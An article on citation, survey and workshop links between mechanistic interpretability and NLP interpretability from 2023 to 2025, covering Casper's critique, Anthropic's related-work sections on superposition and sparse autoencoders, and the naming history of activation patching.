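# Citations, surveys and workshops linking mechanistic interpretability and NLP model analysis, 2023 to 2025

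## Two research communities and the complaint about missing citations

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but the training process, rather than a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers do, usually by studying the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text.

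Two groups of researchers do this work on language models, and for some years they worked largely separately. The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The newer one grew up around Chris Olah, a researcher at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, and around people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. From early 2023, critics publicly accused the newer group of repeating the older group's work without citing it. Reference lists, surveys and workshop programmes can help show whether the two groups have grown closer since then, as long as it is clear what would count as growing closer.

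### How the two communities formed

By 2016 NLP researchers were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks. Most early studies examined recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. Researchers typically asked whether a network that had learned to translate had also picked up something like grammar, and in which layers. Interest widened after the transformer, the architecture behind most present-day language models, arrived in 2017. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for NLP, first met in 2018 and has met every year since alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. In 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own track at its main conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, call this tradition NLP interpretability, or NLPI.

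The newer group started with images. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out a specific task. In computer vision at the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from them. In 2021 the researchers who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. They hoped to reverse engineer a transformer roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

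Many of the people who joined this effort came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models might one day threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the wider alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. So the two groups had few chances to meet. Many NLPI researchers did not know the forum discussions existed, and the forum writers could interpret the academics' silence as lack of interest.

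Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to one community or the other by how its lead authors entered the field, either through Olah's circuits work and the alignment community or through the ACL's interpretability researchers. The term "MI community" therefore identifies people more than methods, and the same experiment could belong to either community depending on who ran it.

### Four terms

The dispute over credit concerns a handful of technical ideas. The oldest in NLPI is probing, or training a small classifier on a model's activations to test what information they contain. For example, one might record a translation model's activation at every word of several thousand sentences and train a classifier to tell nouns from verbs. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about parts of speech, but the model may not use that information. NLPI researchers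 also found that, without a proper experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and by 2022 researchers had published a body of work critiquing the method.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. The experimenter replaces the activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying in one activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes it answer "Rome", that activation probably carries the location.

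Superposition is the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature is some property of the input, such as the colour red or the presence of a French word. A layer with two dimensions might, for instance, hold five features. Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

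A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network used to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary and how to rewrite activations as a combination of a few of its entries. An SAE might turn a list of 512 neuron values into a dozen active entries out of several thousand, one of which responds only to text in Arabic script.

### Casper's charge

The most detailed early complaint came from inside the safety community. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who posts on the forums as scasper, published a twelve-part series in February 2023 on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. In the fifth part, on blind spots, Casper argued that AI safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research, and that they risked doing so again as long as they talked mainly to one another. Casper had often heard people in the community advise junior colleagues to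 start projects rather than spend much time reading the literature. Olah and Neel Nanda, both leading MI researchers, had discussed the post with Casper and commented on it.

Casper's broader complaint was about the field's priorities. In an interview with Daniel Filan a few months later, Casper said that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more of it should aim at finding and fixing faults in real systems. Casper thought the missing citations were one sign that the field had cut itself off from people with useful tools.

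The neglected literature Casper had in mind also extended beyond NLP to program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs to match a specification) and work on image models. NLPI researchers made a closely related complaint on social media during 2023, but theirs concerned work from their own conferences. Evidence that answers one complaint may therefore not answer the other.

### Superposition and entanglement

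One of Casper's longest examples was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the "entanglement" of representations among different neurons. A large literature on disentangling them followed, and by 2022 it had its own survey. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described the vector for a "polysemous" word, one with several meanings, as a "superposition" of the vectors for its senses. In 2017 Olah and colleagues wrote about neurons that respond to unrelated things, and in 2020 they used the words "polysemantic" and "superposition". According to Casper, their 2020 article mentioned the entanglement literature once, without a citation. Two sets of researchers then worked on what Casper considered the same problem under different names.

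Casper conceded that by 2022 the same researchers were discussing related work much more thoroughly. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published in September, five months before Casper's post, states near the start that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea". It points to earlier interpretability papers that had speculated about superposition, to disentanglement, to distributed codes in neuroscience, and to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. On superposition, then, the charge of not naming earlier work applies mainly to the articles of 2017 and 2020. But Casper also faulted another Anthropic paper from 2022, on an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, for including very little about the long history of that idea.

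An experiment by Elhage and colleagues helps distinguish entanglement from superposition. They trained a very small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature was present. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

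The pentagon arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if the arrows have length one, a feature that is fully present also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the two features further round. The network's output step sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81, but the 0.31 remains unless the network learns to subtract it. A network can tolerate such errors when features are rare, because two features seldom occur together.

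Entanglement in the older sense can occur without superposition. Suppose two features in two dimensions are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees away from the neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, so the representation is entangled, but a simple rotation would give each feature its own neuron. With five features and only two neurons, no rotation can do that. Neurons respond to several features in both cases, but the causes differ. Casper seems right that the problem was older than MI readers might have supposed, and "renamed" is fair for part of it. "Reinvented" fits less well, since Elhage and colleagues presented their contribution as a demonstration that superposition occurs and a theory of when it does.

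### Contrast-consistent search and probing

Casper's other example is closer to NLPI's usual subject matter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model treats as true even when its output is false. In their method, contrast-consistent search, they write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the difference caused by the words themselves. Finally, they train a simple linear function that turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true.

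The training uses no answer key. It relies on a fact about truth, namely that a statement and its negation cannot both hold. Write p⁺ for the probability that the method gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. For each question the method tries to minimise

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises pairs that do not add up to one. Answering 0.5 to everything would satisfy that term, so the right-hand term penalises hedging. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The method answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the best version of simply asking the model.

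Casper found the approach promising and called his objections nitpicks. He preferred the name "contrastive probing" and said the method was, strictly speaking, self-supervised, because it depends on pairs of true and false statements. He also complained that Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe but don't engage with the literature on probing, where earlier researchers had already trained probes without ordinary labels. The paper's related-work section has two headings, one on prompting and one on truthfulness.

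Casper did not mention that Burns and colleagues also used ordinary supervised probing as the upper benchmark for their method. They trained a logistic regression on the same activations with the correct answers supplied, and it reached 83.7% accuracy. They did not present probing as a method with a history, so a paper can rely on an older technique that its related-work section does not discuss.

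A closer reading of the probing literature might have made a small difference. A long-standing worry about probes is that a good score does not show what the classifier has learned to detect. Burns and colleagues tested for one form of this problem by training on one dataset and testing on others, and the results mostly carried over. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats a warning from 2023 that the feature found by their method, contrast-consistent search, may not be knowledge. It also describes the method as training a linear probe, and cites Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 work on probes, which is also in the reference list of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Later papers on the method therefore did mention the probing tradition, but the work they cite for it comes from general machine learning, so a count of citations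 to ACL papers would miss it.

### The replies

Several readers of Casper's post welcomed it and said they had seen similar habits elsewhere in AI safety, but others objected. Casper had also argued that explaining a network's mechanism amounts to program synthesis, and that safety researchers were overlooking a mature field. One commenter thought the link was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. The commenter added that scientists have often solved real problems by working on toy ones. Casper did not defend the word "reinventing" in his reply. He accepted the general point about toy problems, but said the ones in question were easy precisely because a person could write the explaining program by hand.

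Another commenter doubted that the missing citations were much of a fault. The commenter argued that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that their different perspectives can be useful. With hindsight, one can find an earlier discussion of almost any paper's topic, but that does not show that somebody had already done the same technical work. The commenter wanted an example of a specific paper that claimed as new what another specific paper already contained. Casper replied that the 2017 and 2020 articles had not only omitted citations but also started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work. The two vocabularies had confused Casper, who believed that the disentanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had produced valuable methods for building more interpretable networks.

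A third reader defended reinvention, arguing that people do not absorb everything they read, so a fresh framing can be a shortcut, and that working something out again teaches skills that reading the answer does not. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but denied that it reliably is, and saw no benefit from it in these cases. On superposition, Casper called the resulting insularity harmful. Neither side offered much evidence about the harm reinvention does, and nobody gave an example of someone losing months to working out a result that was already in print.

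A commenter asked why the inventors of causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network by swapping activations, had not engaged with a closely related series of papers by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the inventors replied that they had known those papers well and thought their own approach importantly different, but had forgotten to cite them in the forum post, and that the forthcoming paper would probably cite them. A missing citation can thus result from a casual publishing format as easily as from ignorance, and some omissions will disappear once a group starts writing for journals and conferences, even if its members read no more widely.

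### What narrowing would look like

The most basic sign that the two communities have become less separate would be that authors cite the earlier work. These citations lead newcomers back to the older papers, but an author can add a background citation, which mentions a work only as context, to a finished manuscript in a minute.

Using earlier work is harder to fake than naming it. In a method citation, authors adopt an NLPI technique and credit its source. In a comparison citation, they run an older technique alongside their own and report both scores. Either shows that somebody read the earlier paper closely enough to use it. Naming and use need separate checks because a paper can use a technique without crediting its source, as Burns and colleagues did with logistic regression.

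The two communities should also cite each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to NLPI researchers who had adopted the circuit framework by 2024, so the MI community already had some influence on NLP. If MI authors do not cite NLPI in return, the older NLPI community gains little from giving the newer MI community an audience.

Both the number of citations to NLPI and its citation share, meaning the fraction of all references that go to that community, can mislead. If a laboratory's typical paper had 50 references in 2022, 5 of them to NLPI, and 150 in 2025, 10 of them to NLPI, the count would have doubled while the share fell from 10% to 6.7%. The share could also shrink even if MI researchers read every NLPI paper as attentively as before, because the MI community accounts for much of the recent growth in interpretability research and so has far more of its own recent work to cite than it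 had in 2022.

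## Related-work sections in Anthropic's papers on features and circuits

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have published a series of papers since 2021, mostly on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each tends to address a problem an earlier one left open, and Olah is an author of all six main papers up to 2025. The related-work sections, where authors explain what earlier research they build on and where they depart from it, are the obvious place to check whether the complaints of 2023 changed the group's habits.

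### Attention heads in 2021, superposition in 2022

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021, more than a year before Casper's post, analyses very small transformers built only from attention layers. NLP researchers had already spent several years studying attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and the paper cites some of their work. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues showed that a few specialised heads contribute most to a translation model's performance, and that many of the others can be deleted with little loss. At BlackboxNLP the same year, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that some heads in BERT, a language model from Google, link verbs to their objects. Anthropic's group therefore cited ACL papers from the start when they concerned the component it was studying.

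By September 2022 the group had moved on to superposition, and its citations had changed as well. Elhage and colleagues arranged their related work under seven headings, including interpretable features, compressed sensing, sparse coding and theories of neural coding in the brain. They gave a prominent place to one language paper, Arora and colleagues' work on word embeddings, which was the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word in every context, so "tie" has the same list whether it means a garment or a drawn match. Arora and colleagues extended their idea about the senses of a word to a large set of "atoms of discourse", a few of which make up any word.

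Elhage and colleagues cite Arora for the history of the idea. They put compressed sensing to work. A theorem from that field states that recovering a list of n numbers, at most k of them non-zero, takes a number of measurements m at least proportional to k log(n/k). In the toy model the measurements are the network's dimensions. If each feature is absent with probability S, about (1 − S)n features are present at a time, and the requirement becomes

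m ≥ C × n × (1 − S) × log(1/(1 − S))

for some constant C. When features are absent 90% of the time, the factor multiplying C × n is about 0.23. At 99% it is about 0.046. By this bound, making features ten times rarer raises the ceiling on how many a network can store by a factor of about five. The authors adapted the theorem in an appendix to limit how much superposition their model could have. Nothing they took from the language literature played a comparable part.

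After publication, readers told the authors about connections to earlier research that they had missed. The authors added the seventh heading for these and said they did not understand the work deeply enough to review it in detail. They also thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work they had missed. A year later, Bricken was the first author of the next major paper on superposition, which covers the language literature much more fully. Neither paper explains the change, though Bricken's arrival or Casper's post, which came out between the two papers, may have contributed.

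### Sparse coding of language

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out to undo superposition in a transformer with a single layer. The part they studied had 512 neurons. They assumed that each activation x, a list of 512 numbers, is approximately a sum of a few fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length one, the dictionary entry for some feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the given text, and b is a constant offset. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find the directions and strengths together by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

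Suppose two neurons have an activation of (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the second reconstruction because its total strength is 5 rather than 7, so training pushes the network towards it. The dictionary is "overcomplete", meaning that it has more entries than there are neurons. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries, eight for every neuron, and used dictionaries of up to 131,072.

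"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that its decomposition is not new and is of a kind commonly used in dictionary learning, an established branch of signal processing. Its related-work section names six earlier groups that applied such methods to language, led by Manaal Faruqui, Sanjeev Arora, Anant Subramanian, Juexiao Zhang, Abhishek Panigrahi and Zeyu Yun.

| Work | What it decomposed | Technique | Where it appeared |
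|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues (2015) | Word embeddings | Sparse coding | ACL conference |
| Arora and colleagues (2018) | Word embeddings | Sparse coding | The ACL's journal, *Transactions* |
| Subramanian and colleagues (2018) | Word embeddings | Sparse autoencoder | AAAI, a general AI conference |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Word embeddings | Dictionary learning | Preprint |
| Panigrahi and colleagues (2019) | Word embeddings | Latent Dirichlet allocation, a way of finding topics | ACL conference |
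| Yun and colleagues (2021) | Activations of a 12-layer transformer | Dictionary learning | Workshop at the ACL's North American conference |

Elhage and colleagues had named only Arora's group from this list in their text. They also cited, without naming the researchers, work that used sparsity to make individual dimensions of word embeddings more meaningful. The number of named predecessors in this line of research therefore rose from one to six in thirteen months.

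The share of citations that go to NLP work is harder to establish. Bricken and colleagues' passage on dictionary learning cites fifteen works, according to a hand count that takes each separately described work once. Nine are recent works by Anthropic, OpenAI or researchers who mostly posted on the alignment forums. The other six are in the table, and four of them appeared in ACL journals, conferences or workshops. The share is therefore 27% if only ACL publications count as NLP, or 40% if all six count because of their subject. The stricter rule excludes Subramanian's paper, which is the closest of the six to the technique Anthropic used. Language papers are probably most concentrated in this passage, so neither percentage can be used to estimate the share in the paper's whole reference list.

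### Who gets credit for the autoencoder

Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on language representations five years before Anthropic did. But when Bricken and colleagues describe their method, they compare it to a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture. They add that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several options.

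Sharkey's team had started from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They invented a set of features, mixed them sparsely, and found that a one-layer autoencoder recovered them almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained. They later obtained an overcomplete set of features from a one-layer transformer, and other researchers associated with the forums extended the work. Bricken and colleagues describe influence passing from Anthropic to Conjecture and the forums, then back to Anthropic. They cite Sharkey for the method and Subramanian as background, although Subramanian's method is recognisably the same.

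That may well be accurate. Authors ought to credit the people they learned from, and if Anthropic learned the technique from Sharkey, saying so is more honest than implying that it came from a 2018 paper. Sharkey's team also worked on a transformer, whose activations change with context, while Subramanian's worked on fixed word embeddings. But the account fits Casper's complaint of the same year fairly well, because it describes a technique with a history in language research reaching Anthropic through people in its own circle. Bricken and colleagues do not say whether Sharkey's team knew of the earlier autoencoder.

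"Towards Monosemanticity" used the model's own neurons as its main baseline. It trained dictionaries on two transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and matched each feature to the closest one in the other model. The median correlation was 0.72 for matched features and 0.46 for matched neurons. The paper also compared individual features with published ones. For example, it found a German detector like one reported by Logan Smith, and features for countries that loosely resembled "region neurons" from an earlier OpenAI paper. The earlier results in that comparison all came from the MI community or people close to it, and none of the six language papers supplied a baseline.

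Bricken and colleagues tried several older dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing an autoencoder, for two reasons. Autoencoders scale easily to very large datasets, and they trained theirs on 8 billion activations. They also worried that the older algorithms might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the transformer could not access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model, so it is less likely to find features the model cannot use.

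NLPI researchers had met a similar worry with probes, and had learned to compare trained networks with random ones. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control, which they describe simply as a further ablation. They trained a dictionary on a transformer with randomised weights, then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, explain each feature and use the explanation to predict when the feature would be active. The random model's features had a higher median score than the real model's, but many of them responded to a single token (a word or fragment of a word), which makes them trivial to explain. Once the researchers set those aside, the real model's features scored higher, while the random model's did about as well as ordinary neurons. They took this as a sign that a dictionary trained on a random network picks up features of the text, because there is little to learn from the network.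 A reader of the probing literature would have expected this problem, but random controls are common enough in machine learning that Bricken and colleagues may have got the idea elsewhere.

Bricken and colleagues mention probing only briefly in their related work. They list linear probing among the many subjects connected to superposition and refer readers to *Toy Models of Superposition* for an in-depth discussion. None of that paper's seven headings is about probing, and its discussion of interpretable features covers word embeddings and individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe only one use of probes, an NLPI technique, and it comes from the MI community. Wes Gurnee and others had used sparse linear probes to find features that might be in superposition.

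### Two descriptions of Yun and colleagues

The work of Yun and colleagues is the best test of the six, because they had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper, and had very similar results. Cunningham and colleagues call their approach similar to Yun's. In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues give Yun's work one sentence, saying that it found an "undercomplete" basis, one with fewer features than dimensions.

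If that description is right, the difference matters. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and a dictionary with fewer entries than dimensions cannot separate them all. Elsewhere in their paper, Bricken and colleagues argue that moving to an overcomplete dictionary looks like a trivial change but makes the task very different, because one must infer a long list of strengths from a shorter list of neuron values. They make this argument about sparse disentanglement methods in general, and it would apply to Yun's. The two descriptions are compatible, since one concerns the type of technique and the other the size of the dictionary. Testing both methods on the same model would have shown how much the size matters in practice, but Bricken and colleagues did not test theirs against Yun's.

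The continuity is easier to see in the features themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that responds almost only to apostrophes, though not to all of them. Two others respond to apostrophes in contractions, one in those like "we'll" and the other in those like "don't". Arora's group had separated the senses of a word from a single embedding, whereas Cunningham's dictionary separates the uses of a punctuation mark from activations that already reflect the surrounding text.

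Other researchers soon cited both literatures. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, cites both Arora's journal article and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Four months later, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) credited sparse dictionary learning to Subramanian and Cunningham in a single citation. This is a more direct acknowledgement than Anthropic had given, since it treats the 2018 and 2023 papers as sources for one method.

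Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) then scaled up the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first released online in 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They describe the autoencoder as one of a family of sparse dictionary learning algorithms and refer readers to a separate related-work section. They cite work by several other groups as well as their own earlier work, which had made the method popular.

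### Comparing findings in 2025

Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two teams also divided the earlier literature between them. Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to the companion paper for previous research on circuit methods. Their own related-work section covers nine of the topics they studied, including multi-step reasoning, multilingual processing, arithmetic and refusals. NLP researchers had already published on many of these topics, so whether two groups found the same thing matters more here than who had the idea first.

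For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied multi-step reasoning by giving Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out Texas first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, but it also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They judged these results consistent with earlier studies, which had found two-step recall in some cases but not all. They also reported an explanation from the earlier work for why models sometimes fail at such questions. The model may complete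 the first step only after the layers that could carry out the second.

They are more critical of earlier work on arithmetic. They credit Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues with using causal mediation analysis to identify the main components involved, and another team with showing that the representations of numbers contain wave-like patterns. But they say that neither study explained how the model turns those representations into an answer. They also describe Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues' argument that language models add numbers with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually give the right answer. The companion paper found that Haiku works out the last digit of a sum and its approximate size along separate paths, which is somewhat similar to Nikankin's account.

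Lindsey and colleagues say that earlier researchers had already found language-specific input and output stages in multilingual models, with shared processing in between. They present their contribution as a more detailed view of the same process, obtained with more precise interventions.

Writing these paragraphs takes much more reading than listing names, because saying that a result agrees with earlier work or goes further requires knowing what that work found. The citations are still not comparison citations in the strict sense. They compare results in words, and the related-work section gives no scores for an older technique run on Haiku alongside the new one.

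Lindsey and colleagues accept that a linear probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model once somebody has thought of it. But they argue that thinking of the hypothesis is usually the hard part, and that a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in an attribution graph within ten minutes. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this judgement subjective and say they made no blinded comparison. They also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. An NLPI researcher could reasonably ask how much a few well-chosen probes would have revealed in the same time.

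The acknowledgements are another small sign of contact. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes comments from outside researchers at organisations such as Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture, but none from anyone in an NLP interpretability group. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues thanked 35 people for reviewing a draft, including Nikankin, whose work on arithmetic they discuss, and Yonatan Belinkov, a prominent NLP interpretability researcher and an organiser of BlackboxNLP. Two out of 35 is not many, but a reviewer who knows the older literature can catch an omission before publication.

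### An older technique from a forum

The most recent paper in the series is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic announced on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. It reports that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set. Gurnee and colleagues found these representations by refining an existing tool, the logit lens.

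A transformer produces its next word by multiplying its final activation by a fixed matrix, W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at once. This works poorly in early layers, because the model does not yet encode information in the form that W expects. Gurnee and colleagues therefore insert a correction:

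lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix J measures how a small change in h would, on average, change the final activation at that position in the text or any later one. J is estimated separately for each layer from a thousand prompts. If J left h unchanged, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens. The correction makes activations readable in layers where the logit lens gives nonsense, although the corrected readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

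The authors use earlier work here by adopting a known technique, stating its assumptions, and explaining where their version does better. But the logit lens comes from a 2020 LessWrong post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. NLP researchers have since used it widely, including in several of the multilingual studies that Lindsey and colleagues discuss. Because the technique originated on a forum rather than in NLP research, citing it is not a sign that the two communities are coming together.

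The outside literature that matters most to the paper's introduction is from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when one specialised process makes it available to many others. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory responded to Anthropic's use of it, in Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

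### Growth in length and growth in share

These sections grew unevenly. The 2022 paper covered more fields than its successor, in which Bricken and colleagues discussed only three topics and referred readers back to the earlier paper for the rest. Lindsey and colleagues likewise left circuit methods entirely to the companion paper. The clearest growth is in the coverage of particular lines of language research, first in the names cited for sparse coding and then in the discussion of other people's findings in 2025.

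None of this shows that a larger fraction of Anthropic's references now goes to NLP, because that fraction depends heavily on what else a paper covers. Five consecutive entries in the reference list of Elhage and colleagues are a textbook on biological circuits, a review of a type of model architecture, and three papers Olah co-wrote. These five aren't a representative sample, but they illustrate how other fields and the group's own work add to the list. The 2025 paper on Haiku covers medical diagnosis, which has its own clinical literature, and the 2026 paper needs citations on human consciousness. Citations on either subject would lower the NLP share even if the researchers had read just as much NLP.

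Anthropic is also an unusual laboratory to generalise from. Its online articles have no page limit, so they can review earlier work on nine topics where a conference paper might have room for one or two. Anthropic's authors also choose their own reviewers, whereas a researcher who submits to an ACL conference may get a reviewer who insists on adding a missing citation. The papers share many authors, so they are closer to one group's changing habits than to several independent cases. The outside comparison also overlaps with this group, since Cunningham, whose team called its approach similar to Yun's in 2023, is a listed author on *Scaling Monosemanticity* and both papers from March 2025.

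## Who is credited with activation patching

Anthropic's papers show the citation habits of one group. Activation patching is a useful case for studying how safety researchers elsewhere cite earlier work, because researchers in both mechanistic interpretability and NLP use it, it has at least six names, and its early uses on language models are easy to date.

### A patch in numbers

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and let the score be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose the score is 4. On a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", it is −2, because the model now prefers "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the output of one component, say an attention head, with what that head produced on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The score rises to 2.5. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching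 in Language Models*, express such a result as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

Patching this one head restores three-quarters of the effect. Repeating the experiment for every component shows where the model processes the landmark. The percentages need not add up to 100, because later components pass on the results of earlier ones.

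### Two papers from April 2020

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has an effect of its own. Judea Pearl and others had worked out how to separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Vig and colleagues wanted causal evidence, which probing could not give, and treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

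Their case study was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", OpenAI's language model GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes when the sentence contains "man". They called the resulting proportional change in the ratio the indirect effect, so doubling the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 would give an indirect effect of 1. This is the same as the Eiffel Tower experiment except in how the result is expressed. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

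Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts posted their own version the same month and presented it at BlackboxNLP. They called the swap an interchange intervention and used it to test whether a network carries out a particular procedure. Geiger, Potts and others developed the method further in 2021. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says Mary and John went to the store, then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should complete it with "Mary". A simple procedure would check whether the repeated name came first or second, then choose the name in the other position. If an activation carries the outcome of that check, swapping in its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model answer "John". The researchers make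 many such swaps and measure how often the network does what the procedure predicts, a percentage they call interchange intervention accuracy.

The two 2020 papers use the same operation for different purposes. Vig and colleagues measured how much of an effect passes through a component, while Geiger's group tested a hypothesis about what the component represents.

### New names, and some new methods

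In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching, which they called causal tracing, to look for where GPT models store facts. They corrupted the original prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode its subject, instead of writing a second prompt. Safety researchers added path patching and causal scrubbing. Path patching lets a copied activation affect only one chosen component further on. In causal scrubbing, researchers write down which parts of a network matter for a task, replace activations that should make no difference with ones from other inputs, and check that the network's behaviour stays the same.

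Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to Meng's paper in his popular 2022 guide to the field, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both applied it to neural networks earlier. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's paper and Meng's, so Nanda's attribution still gave NLP researchers some of the credit.

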